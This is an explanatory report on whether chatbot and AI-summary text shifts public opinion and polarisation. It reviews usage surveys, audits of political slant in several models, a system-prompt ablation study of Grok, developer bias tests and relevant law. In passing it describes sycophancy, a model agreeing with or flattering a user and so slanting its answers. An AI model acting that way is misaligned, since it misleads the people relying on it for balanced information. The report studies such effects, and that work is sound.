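# How language model outputs may shape public opinion and contribute to polarisation

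## The question, the terms and the scale of use

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do the AI summaries that search engines place above their results and the assistants that finish people's sentences in emails. Researchers in political science, psychology and computer science study whether this text changes public opinion, and whether it moves people's views further apart or closer together.

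Suppose two people each ask a language model for a short summary of a bus strike in a large city. The first reads that drivers walked out on Monday after two years without a pay rise and that their union objects to eleven-hour shifts. The second reads that the walkout left 200,000 passengers without a bus and that hospitals reported missed appointments. Both read that talks resume on Thursday, and every statement in both summaries is true. But the first summary focuses on workers' rights and the second on public disruption, so the two readers might give slightly different answers if a pollster asked them that evening whether the city should let its bus drivers strike.

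A single summary of one strike hardly matters, but it starts to matter if a model describes most strikes, wherever they happen, from the passengers' point of view and millions of people read those summaries.

### From a model's leaning to public opinion

Models can shape public opinion in this way only if five conditions hold: the model has a leaning, the leaning appears in its text, readers respond to it, their response lasts, and many people are affected in a related way. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

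A leaning is a consistent tendency of a model's outputs to favour one side of an issue, or one set of values, measured against a stated baseline. The same outputs can show different leanings against different baselines. A model whose answers are to the left of the average American voter may be to the right of the average Swede, and a text that agrees with most economists about tariffs can look partisan when compared with the programme of a party that supports them.

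The leaning must then appear in what people read. A model may pick the pro-union option on a multiple-choice questionnaire and still write balanced strike summaries, because the questionnaire forces a choice and the summary does not. A leaning that does appear may show only as emphasis, which is how much space, prominence and favourable wording an output gives to one consideration compared with others. Framing is related to emphasis and means presenting the same facts so that one interpretation stands out. The two strike summaries differ mainly in which facts they include. If they had contained identical facts under the headlines "Drivers fight for rest breaks" and "Strike brings city to a halt", they would have differed only in framing.

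Readers may not respond at all. Somebody with a settled view of unions can read either version without changing their mind, and somebody who suspects bias may discount the text. Researchers can test for an effect by randomly assigning readers to different versions and comparing their opinions afterwards, as they have done with summaries of historical events. A change in opinion measured two minutes after reading may still disappear within a week, especially if the reader encounters the opposing account in the meantime, so a follow-up survey is needed to find out whether it lasts.

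The last condition, that the nudges line up, turns private influence into public influence. If a model randomly nudged half its readers towards the drivers and half towards the passengers, average opinion in the city would not change. The nudges must either all point one way or follow some trait of the reader, such as party. Both are possible. A few products dominate the market. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 24% use Google's Gemini, with every other chatbot further behind. One company's model can therefore set the emphasis for a large part of a country. But companies also personalise answers using information the system has or infers about the user. In an audit by Princeton researchers, ChatGPT's personalised answers leaned slightly towards each user's own party (CITP Blog,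 *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026).

It also matters how the slanted text came about. Default output is what a model writes when nobody has told it to take a side, as with the strike summaries. Directed persuasion is output from a model that someone has instructed or trained to change a person's mind. The instruction may be in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model and that users usually do not see. Experiments on directed persuasion measure how well a model can persuade when it is made to try, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a person simply asks for the news. Default output can also be affected by sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. A person who begins by complaining about the missing buses may get the passengers' version for that reason alone.

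### Three meanings of polarisation

Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on issues, such as how far apart Democrats and Republicans are on the minimum wage. Affective polarisation is hostility towards people on the other political side, such as a parent's unhappiness when a child marries someone from the other party. One can rise while the other falls. For example, two parties could agree more about the minimum wage than they did twenty years ago but be more hostile to each other.

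Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. Despite the name, it happens within a single group. For example, six people who mildly oppose a bus strike may well oppose it firmly after discussing it over lunch, even without hearing from any drivers. The term matters for chatbots because a sycophantic one could influence a user as a like-minded colleague would.

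### How to read a shift in opinion

Experiments in this field often ask for opinions on a scale from 0 (full opposition) to 100 (full support). If readers of the passengers' summary average 50 on the drivers' right to strike and readers of the drivers' summary average 53, the shift is 3 points. Everyone could have moved by 3 points, or one reader in ten could have moved by 30 while the rest stayed put, so a 3-point shift does not mean that 3% of readers changed sides.

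Whether 3 points is a lot depends on how widely the answers spread. Researchers therefore also report an effect size, written d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers (the standard deviation):

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

On a divisive topic the standard deviation might be 25, so a 3-point shift gives d = 0.12. On a topic where most people give similar answers it might be 10, and the same shift gives d = 0.3. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader in the shifted group scores higher than about 55% of the other group in the first case and about 62% in the second. Psychologists by convention call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so 0.12 is below the benchmark for a small effect.

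However, the convention does not measure the practical importance of a shift. If the public's opinions formed a bell curve centred on 50, again with a standard deviation of 25, moving everybody up by 3 points would raise the share above the midpoint from 50% to nearly 55%. That would be enough to decide a tied referendum if people voted as they answered and the shift reached all of them, but both are large assumptions.

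### Four ways for opinion to move

An average shift, large or small, does not reveal whether people have moved apart. Take two groups of equal size, one averaging 30 on the 100-point scale and the other 70. The overall mean is 50 and the gap between the groups is 40. A model could then act on them in any of these ways:

| What happens | Lower group | Upper group | Overall mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
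| Nothing yet | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Everyone moves up 3 points | 33 | 73 | 53 | 40 |
| Everyone moves a tenth of the way towards 45 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 49.5 | 36 |
| Each group moves a tenth further from 50 | 28 | 72 | 50 | 44 |
| Only the upper group moves up 3 points | 30 | 73 | 51.5 | 43 |

When everyone moves up by 3, the model has changed public opinion but not polarisation. When each group instead moves away from 50, the gap grows by a tenth but the mean stays the same, so a pollster who tracked only the mean would report no change.

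The pull towards 45 narrows the gap between the groups from 40 to 36, and moving everybody the same fraction of the way towards any other target would narrow it by the same amount. A person at position x who moves a fraction k of the way towards a target t ends up at (1 − k)x + kt. The target cancels when one group's position is subtracted from the other's, so the new gap is (1 − k) times the old one, or 0.9 × 40 = 36. If the model had pulled everybody a tenth of the way towards 90, the groups would be at 36 and 72 and the mean would have risen to 54, but the gap would still be 36. A heavily one-sided model can therefore bring people closer together. A model that is balanced on average can also drive them apart, if it gives each side more of what that side already thinks.

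Influence and polarisation are therefore separate questions, and a study must report results for each group to answer the one about polarisation. A rise of 1.5 points in the overall mean could equally mean that everyone moved by 1.5 or that the upper group moved by 3 and the lower group ignored the text. The table also covers only ideological polarisation, so hostility between the groups must be measured separately.

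### How many people read this text

Many adults in the United States use chatbots, but far fewer get news from them. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and 42% used them to search for information. Only 13% said yes when asked whether they used them to get news. A later Pew survey, from August, instead asked how often people got news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults said they did so at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% said rarely and 65% said never. Just 1% named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news.

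Other countries show a similar pattern. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from Oxford's Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, reports that 10% of people across the countries surveyed use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and that 1% call AI their main source. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, points out that use was not rising in the United States or Britain in the same data. This seems to conflict with Pew's American trend. Perhaps more Americans now occasionally use a chatbot for news while the number who do so every week has not changed, but this is a guess.

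AI search summaries reach far more people, who see them without having to look for them. In August 2026, 77% of US adults said they came across such summaries at least sometimes, up from 65% in 2025, and 59% said they did so often or extremely often, up from 45%. Eddy (2026) notes in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that part of the rise may be people noticing them more. People may also see summaries without reading them. When Pew asked in February whether people ever read them, 60% said yes. These figures cover all kinds of searches, not just those for news. According to the Reuters Institute, Google withholds its summaries from some news queries, particularly those on breaking news, but shows them for searches about the background. For example, a search for "bus strike" on the day it starts might bring up newspaper stories, while a search a week later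 for why the drivers walked out might bring up a summary.

Some groups are more likely than others to get news from chatbots. Among the Reuters Institute's respondents, 17% of the youngest age group did so, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use was also high among people extremely interested in news (19%), the very left-wing (16%) and the very right-wing (15%). People in these last three groups tend to have made up their minds already, which should make them harder to persuade.

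In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults, chatbots came last of fifteen sources of information about the government, with 7% trusting them a great deal or quite a bit. But much of the distrust comes from people who don't use chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, against 17% of non-users. The people who read chatbots' answers are therefore much more likely to believe them than a poll of the whole public suggests.

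### Why election estimates run from 8% to 40%

Estimates of how many people turned to AI for the American midterm elections of November 2026 differ by a factor of five. A Pew survey of 5,273 people between 12 and 18 October put the figure at 8% of adults (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Two civic organisations, the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, put it at 40%. CITP Blog quotes both figures and attributes the difference to how pollsters ask the question. It doesn't give the question wording or the make-up of the sample for the 40% figure, so the exact causes of the gap remain unclear. Other surveys from the same year show how easily such a gap can arise.

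The cut-off for counting someone as a user can by itself explain most of the difference between estimates of use. In Haner's data on news, 3% of adults get news from chatbots often. Including those who do so sometimes raises the share to 15%, and including those who do so rarely raises it to 35%. The broadest definition gives a figure almost twelve times that of the narrowest, even though both use the same respondents' answers to the same question.

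Estimates of use also depend on the subject a survey covers. AP-NORC found that 11% of adults got information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day and another 11% at least once a week. When the same people were asked where they would go first to check a piece of news about the midterms, 4% named a chatbot and 37% an internet search. Pew's question was also narrow, since it covered only the 2026 elections. A person who asks a chatbot whether tariffs raise grocery prices is getting political information but may reasonably answer no to Pew's question.

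Surveys also differ in whether they measure actual or expected use. In May 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates, and 15% said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026). Pew's October figure for actual use is about half that, although it came only weeks before the vote, when interest was probably near its peak. Part of the difference must come from who was surveyed. Pew's sample represents all adults, including those who never vote, whereas Change Research recruited registered voters through online advertisements and text messages, which probably brings in people who are comfortable with technology. A September survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation also covered voters, and about one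 in five said they consulted chatbots for election news and voting, as reported in Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026).

"AI" covers more than chatbots, so a respondent asked about using AI may count the summary at the top of a Google search. That could greatly raise the reported total for AI use, because 62% of the voters in the Change Research poll expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. It is unknown how many of those searches bring up a summary.

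Pew's 8% is best read as the share of adults who knowingly consulted a chatbot about this particular election. With some 270 million adults in the country, that is still more than 20 million people. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults, according to the breakdown that Lee (2026) gives in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, a Korean blog post about the survey. Of those who consulted a chatbot, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had met elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote. In the Change Research poll, 9% of undecided voters expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans, even though undecided voters might seem to need the help most.

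Logs of what people typed avoid the problems of memory and wording, though the users may not be typical. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the political scientist Jonathan Nagler examined conversations with the chatbot Grok and others donated by ChatGPT users, and classed between 5% and 18% of the queries as political. Users asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for. This is only partly reassuring, because some factual answers still leave room for emphasis. An answer about a candidate's record on immigration, unlike one about the date of an election, has to pick a few facts out of many, much as the strike summaries did.

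## Where a model's leanings come from and how they are measured

A model that has to pick a few facts out of many may keep picking the same kind. This leaning can come from its initial training text, from later training that rewards some answers over others, or from the system prompt.

### Training text and later training

Developers begin by training a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, puts the collection used for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, at 250 billion words from libraries, websites, social media, news reports and speech transcripts. Such a collection has political leanings even though nobody chooses them. If most articles about strikes open with stranded passengers, the model will learn to predict stranded passengers after a headline about a strike.

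Rival companies' models may lean in similar directions because they are trained on much of the same internet text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) compared models from five families and found that they stated largely similar opinions on contested topics and added similar slants when they edited people's posts. The researchers suggest overlapping training data as a possible reason. The same explanation may apply to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk promotes it as an alternative to "woke" AI, yet in a 2026 test it gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* says this is likely because xAI trained Grok on the same data as its rivals, or on their outputs. Both explanations are guesses, because developers rarely publish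 their training data and outsiders can't repeat the training with a different mix of text to see what changes.

To turn a program that predicts words into a chatbot, developers put it through a further stage of training. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of whatever these judges preferred. If the judges keep choosing the drivers' version of the bus strike because it sounds kinder, the model learns to write that version, even though no one asked the judges what they think of unions. Models are generally more liberal after this stage than before it.

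Developers can also write the preferences down. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company has, since early 2024, rewarded its Claude models during training for answers that fit written descriptions of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and another is not to push people to challenge their own perspectives. Traits like these work against a political lean, but they are also value judgements, and a good teacher might disagree with the second because they see challenging people's perspectives as most of their job.

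### The system prompt: Grok on X

A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model. Anthropic uses Claude's system prompt to ask for balanced information and neutral terms, and reports that the prompt can substantially change the answers. If a company publishes its prompt, outsiders can study the prompt's effects much more easily than those of training, because they can delete one sentence and compare the outputs.

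Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses Grok to give background on other people's posts. They took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, each from a different account, and ran every post through Grok five times with the instructions xAI has published for the feature. Each answer consisted of three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170. Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

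Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Of the claims about pro-life posts, a majority supported the post and only 4% opposed it. The researchers summarise the difference as a support bias:

support bias = P(claim is pro-life, given a pro-life post) − P(claim is pro-choice, given a pro-choice post)

A value of zero would mean that Grok backed both kinds of post equally often. The estimate was 0.24 (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.38), meaning that a claim was about 24 percentage points more likely to back the post if the post was pro-life. A matching measure of how often Grok contradicted posts also tilted towards the pro-life side, but by only 0.04.

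X's instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good answer, and the researchers left out each in turn. One is to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives ("based" is internet slang for unafraid of unpopular opinions). Adding this guideline to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20. Without it, neither bias was statistically distinguishable from zero.

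The guideline does not mention abortion. Presumably Grok treated the pro-choice view as the mainstream narrative, so a general instruction to be contrarian produced a slant on abortion. On a subject where Grok takes the conservative view to be mainstream, the same instruction might produce a slant to the left, but the researchers tested only abortion, using posts from 2016. A small support bias could also remain without the guideline, because the estimate from 78 posts is too imprecise to detect a bias of, say, 0.04. Even so, this is unusually good evidence about where a leaning came from, because the researchers changed one sentence and kept the model the same.

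### What each method of measurement misses

The oldest method is to give the model a political questionnaire. In early 2026 Danish researchers asked models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral to take positions on statements from candidate tests, the online quizzes that match Danish voters with politicians (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026). Questionnaires are easy to run, and politicians have often answered the same questions, so their answers can be compared with the model's. But a model that refuses to answer gets no score. When researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude repeatedly declined. A single left–right score can also hide differences on particular topics. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*,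 Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that closed models scored markedly more progressive on cultural questions than openly downloadable ones, and they argue for measuring several dimensions separately.

Questionnaire answers can also change with the form of the question. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two mundane policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, on a scale from 0 to 100, varying only which foreign power supported the policy. When DeepSeek's model returned just a number, its ratings averaged 85 with American support and 81 with Russian support, and an auditor who collected only numbers would have called it indifferent to the sponsor. When he also asked for a short justification, the averages fell to 75 and 48.

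A model's stated opinions also don't reliably predict what it does in other tasks. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' data, the correlation between the opinions models stated and the slant they added when editing posts was only 0.41. The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but tended to slant posts against it when editing them.

Paired prompts get closer to how partisans use chatbots. The tester asks for the same thing from opposite sides, such as an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one in favour of the Republicans', and checks whether the responses are equally thorough. This detects a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, but misses one that writes two excellent essays on request and mentions only one side when somebody asks a neutral question. The grading can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring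 political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked.

Slant can also be measured by asking readers. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, which produced 180,126 judgements. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant,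 particularly among Republicans.

The agreement between the parties matters because Republicans alone might have been complaining about any answer they disliked. However, readers can judge only what is on the page, so someone who has never heard about the eleven-hour shifts cannot notice that the passengers' version of the bus strike omits them. Public ratings are therefore better at detecting loaded language than omissions.

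The last method is to give models large numbers of realistic writing tasks. IssueBench, the best-known collection, contains 3,916 task templates drawn from real users' requests. Researchers combine the templates with political issues and count how many of the resulting texts support each side. Another model does the counting because there are too many texts for people to read. The count doesn't measure how persuasive the texts are.

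### Six models on Swedish politics

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, used IssueBench templates before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. The team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, took 97 policy proposals from three online voter guides and added ten of their own. They combined the 107 issues with 77 writing tasks in Swedish, from speeches to social media captions, and wrote neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of each combination. This produced 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or 148,302 in total. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the texts on a five-step scale from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it, with a separate label for refusals.

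The table shows what the models wrote in response to the neutral prompts. The first column of figures counts the issues on which at least half of a model's texts were balanced, and the second counts those on which at least half gave only arguments in favour. The other columns show the average distance between the model's position and a party's, across the 97 issues on which the voter guides record the parties' positions. Positions are scored from −2 (completely against) to +2 (completely for). The Social Democrats are a centre-left party and Sweden's largest, the Moderates are the centre-right party that held the prime minister's office at the time, and the Sweden Democrats are nationalist and conservative.

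| Model | Issues with mostly balanced text | Issues with mostly one-sided support | Distance to Social Democrats | Distance to Moderates | Distance to Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
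| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They conclude that no model leans clearly towards any party. The title of Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), is a slightly stronger claim.

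The evidence for a middle position is weaker than that title suggests. The voter guides code every party as −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each issue, never as 0. A model that wrote balanced text on every issue would always score 0, so its distance to any party would be the average strength of that party's positions, between 1 and 2. All the distances in the table fall in that range. The party nearest to such a model would be the one that most often says "agree" or "disagree" rather than "completely agree" or "completely disagree", whatever its politics. A small distance to the Social Democrats may therefore mean that a model shares their views, or only that the model avoids taking sides and the party avoids strong answers.

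The models also tended to go along with the wording of the task. No model wrote mostly negative text about any neutrally worded issue. One of the researchers' examples of a neutral task, an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, invites arguments in favour. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, though few Swedes would support both. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against treating support for a proposal as a sign of ideology, since the proposals point in different political directions.

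A tendency to agree with a prompt's wording cannot explain Grok's results, because all six models received the same prompts. Grok scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Act, so it leaned in the conservative direction on both. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. It was also more favourable than the others to banning burqas in public and to life sentences for teenagers. These differences between Grok and the other models are the firmest result in the study, although the team had not yet finished a two-person check of a sample of 540 labels.

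### Six models on American politics

In mid-2026 The Washington Post published a much smaller test using American political questions and found a clear lean to the left. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the Post put questions designed by researchers to six models, switched personalisation off and asked for 30-word answers. A reporter then scored whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

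| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave far more answers with only left-leaning arguments than with only right-leaning ones. GPT-5.5's 3% was a single answer, which implies that the test had around 30 questions. Each question therefore moves a model's score by about 3 points, which is too coarse to rank Claude against Grok, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is clear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

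Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini the most balanced of the six, but they are balanced in different ways. Grok gave nearly as many right-leaning answers as left-leaning ones, but on most questions it presented only one side. Gemini usually presented both. A person who asks Grok about a single issue will probably get a one-sided answer, even though Grok might lean the other way on a different issue.

Answer length probably explains part of the difference between the Swedish and American results. The Swedish prompts allowed several hundred words, which leaves room for an opposing argument, while the American limit of 30 words leaves very little. But the limit did not force models to take a side, since Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words nearly every time. Differences between model versions can't fully explain why the results diverge, because DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 were in both tests.

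The difference in scoring matters more. The Post counted how many answers left out one side entirely. The Chalmers team averaged each model's position on each issue and measured how far that average was from the positions of eight parties, so a text for a left-wing proposal and a text for a right-wing one could offset each other. A model that mildly supports most of what it is asked to write about, as most of these did, therefore ends up in the middle, though it could still score as one-sided on the Post's measure.

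The two countries also provide different points of comparison. Bruinsma and colleagues note that earlier research with a similar set-up in the United States, using writing tasks rather than short answers, found that all the models leaned towards the Democrats. This suggests that the choice of task is not the main reason for the difference. Sweden is generally to the left of the United States on taxes and welfare, so a text in favour of generous public health care may sound like the Democrats to a reader in Ohio and like almost any party to a reader in Sweden. The two audits are therefore compatible, since the same models can lean left by American standards and show no detectable party preference by Swedish ones.

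### The dispute over the baseline

People disagree about which baseline to measure political answers against. One option is the median voter, whose views fall in the middle of the electorate. The Decoder points out that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both argued against the death penalty, although Gallup's polls have found majority support for it among Americans for decades. By this standard the two models lean left, but so would an answer that gave each side equal space, because the median American supports the death penalty. A model that followed the median voter would also have to give different answers in different countries and change them whenever public opinion shifted.

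Expert opinion is a better standard for questions of fact. The Decoder argues that answers should not be sorted into left and right at all, because some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. Where that is true, an answer that leaves out the right-leaning position is accurate rather than biased. But the test also covered issues such as higher taxes on the wealthy and government-run health insurance. Economists can estimate how much such taxes would raise, but they have no special authority on whether they are fair. Conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights probably explain some, but not most, of GPT-5.5's 80%.

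Both OpenAI and Anthropic aim to give competing views roughly equal space, except on settled questions. Anthropic wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts one-sided coverage as bias where multiple legitimate viewpoints exist. Under either rule, somebody at the company must first decide which questions are open, and much of the political argument is over which ones are. Equal space is also easier to apply to two parties than to the eight in Sweden's parliament.

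When a model's answer is compared with a reference text, such as the Wikipedia article on the subject, anyone can look up the text and count what the model left out. But the test then measures distance from Wikipedia, so if the article's editors lean one way, a model that leans the same way will appear neutral. Many models have also learned from Wikipedia and might score well by repeating it. OpenAI wrote its own reference answers to show what objectivity should look like, but even those did not get a perfect score from its grader.

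Chupilkin's experiment avoids much of this problem because it compares a model only with itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same policies an average score of 85 when the United States supported them and 36 when Russia did. The sponsor's name therefore made a difference of 49 points, which can be measured without knowing the correct score. The difference may not be a fault, and Chupilkin accepts that trust in a country can be relevant to whether a joint cyber system would work. His method also finds only leanings that a changed label can trigger, so it would reveal little about which facts a model selects when it summarises a strike.

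For a study of public opinion, the most useful comparison is often with what people would have read otherwise. If a chatbot's account of the strike replaces a newspaper story that was just as sympathetic to the passengers, the chatbot's leaning makes no difference to public opinion, however far it is from the median voter's view.

### What developers test

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, contains about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics. The questions range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. It then gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The company reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.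 Neutral questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced more, especially the liberal ones. The test does not cover answers that use web search.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, show any sign of political bias. If 5% of responses were political, the bottom of the range that Jonathan Nagler found in real conversations, fewer than one political response in 500 would show signs of bias. This is very hard to reconcile with the Post's 80%, even allowing for a newer model and a 30-word limit. The two evidently count different things. The Post counted an answer as one-sided if it made a case for only one side, even a reasonable one, and OpenAI's grader may well pass many such answers.

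Anthropic's published test of even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The comparison was not quite equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini ran without. The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could have biased the results towards Claude models, but its verdicts on even-handedness matched GPT-5's 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time.

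High scores on this test are compatible with the Post's results because Anthropic's prompts largely came from users who had already taken a side. GPT-5 scored 89% on Anthropic's test, while its successor, GPT-5.5, gave mostly left-leaning answers in the Post's. Anthropic's test shows that a conservative who asks for a conservative essay will usually get a good one, but it provides much less evidence about what an undecided person gets. Anthropic still reports on political even-handedness in the safety documents it publishes with new models, and it has released the test so that others can run it.

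### What the law requires

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply. Hall similarly complained in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had offered no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's two principles into their contracts. The order mainly forbids developers to encode partisan judgements intentionally, so a lean that a model picked up unintentionally from the internet seems to fall outside its wording. It also does not cover the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

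European law covers products for the public, but Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that it barely addresses political slant. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The researchers read those risks as illegal, false or discriminatory content, and a slanted but accurate explanation is none of these. The Act imposes stricter duties on systems intended to influence votes, but X does not offer "Explain this post" for that purpose, so they do not apply to it. Those duties are also not in effect yet, because an amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

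The Digital Services Act, which already applies, obliges platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to investigate and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count a biased output as such a risk. Their case is less convincing here than for the AI Act, because a feature that systematically favours one side of the abortion debate could plausibly count as harming civic discourse. In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), the same five researchers state more flatly that neither law directly addresses the subtler ways AI can shape opinions. But they concede in their paper that the obstacle is partly a lack of evidence. A regulator would want proof that slanted text affects its readers, and the Grok audit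 measured only the text the feature produced.

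## How summaries shift readers through selection and framing

Summaries are a good place to look for such proof, because a summary can affect its readers even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a model has to reduce a 900-word article about the bus strike to four sentences. It must choose which facts to keep, order and word them, and attribute claims to the people who made them. The model makes these choices together as it writes, but each one can change the emphasis.

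### Selection, order, wording and attribution

A summary might have room for only six of an article's thirty facts. The two strike summaries described earlier differed mainly in which facts they kept. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) compared left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist American reports of the same events and found that this kind of bias mostly took the form of extra information around the central facts. For example, when Donald Trump held back military aid to Ukraine, the left-leaning headline mentioned that he did so days before calling Ukraine's president. The right-leaning headline left out the call and gave the administration's explanation, concern about corruption.

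The order of points in a summary matters because some people read only the first sentence. The order of the source matters too, because models do not draw evenly on a long text. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, split news interviews and product reviews into thirds and compared each third with the model's summary. In 4% to 8% of cases, the summary was clearly closer in meaning to the opening than to the middle. News articles usually open with whatever the editor considered most important, so a model that favours openings will tend to repeat the editor's emphasis.

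Framing comes from word choice. Lee and colleagues give the example of a shooting at a demonstration in Portland, where one outlet called the shooter a "suspect" and the person he shot a "protester", while another called them the "gunman" and the "victim".

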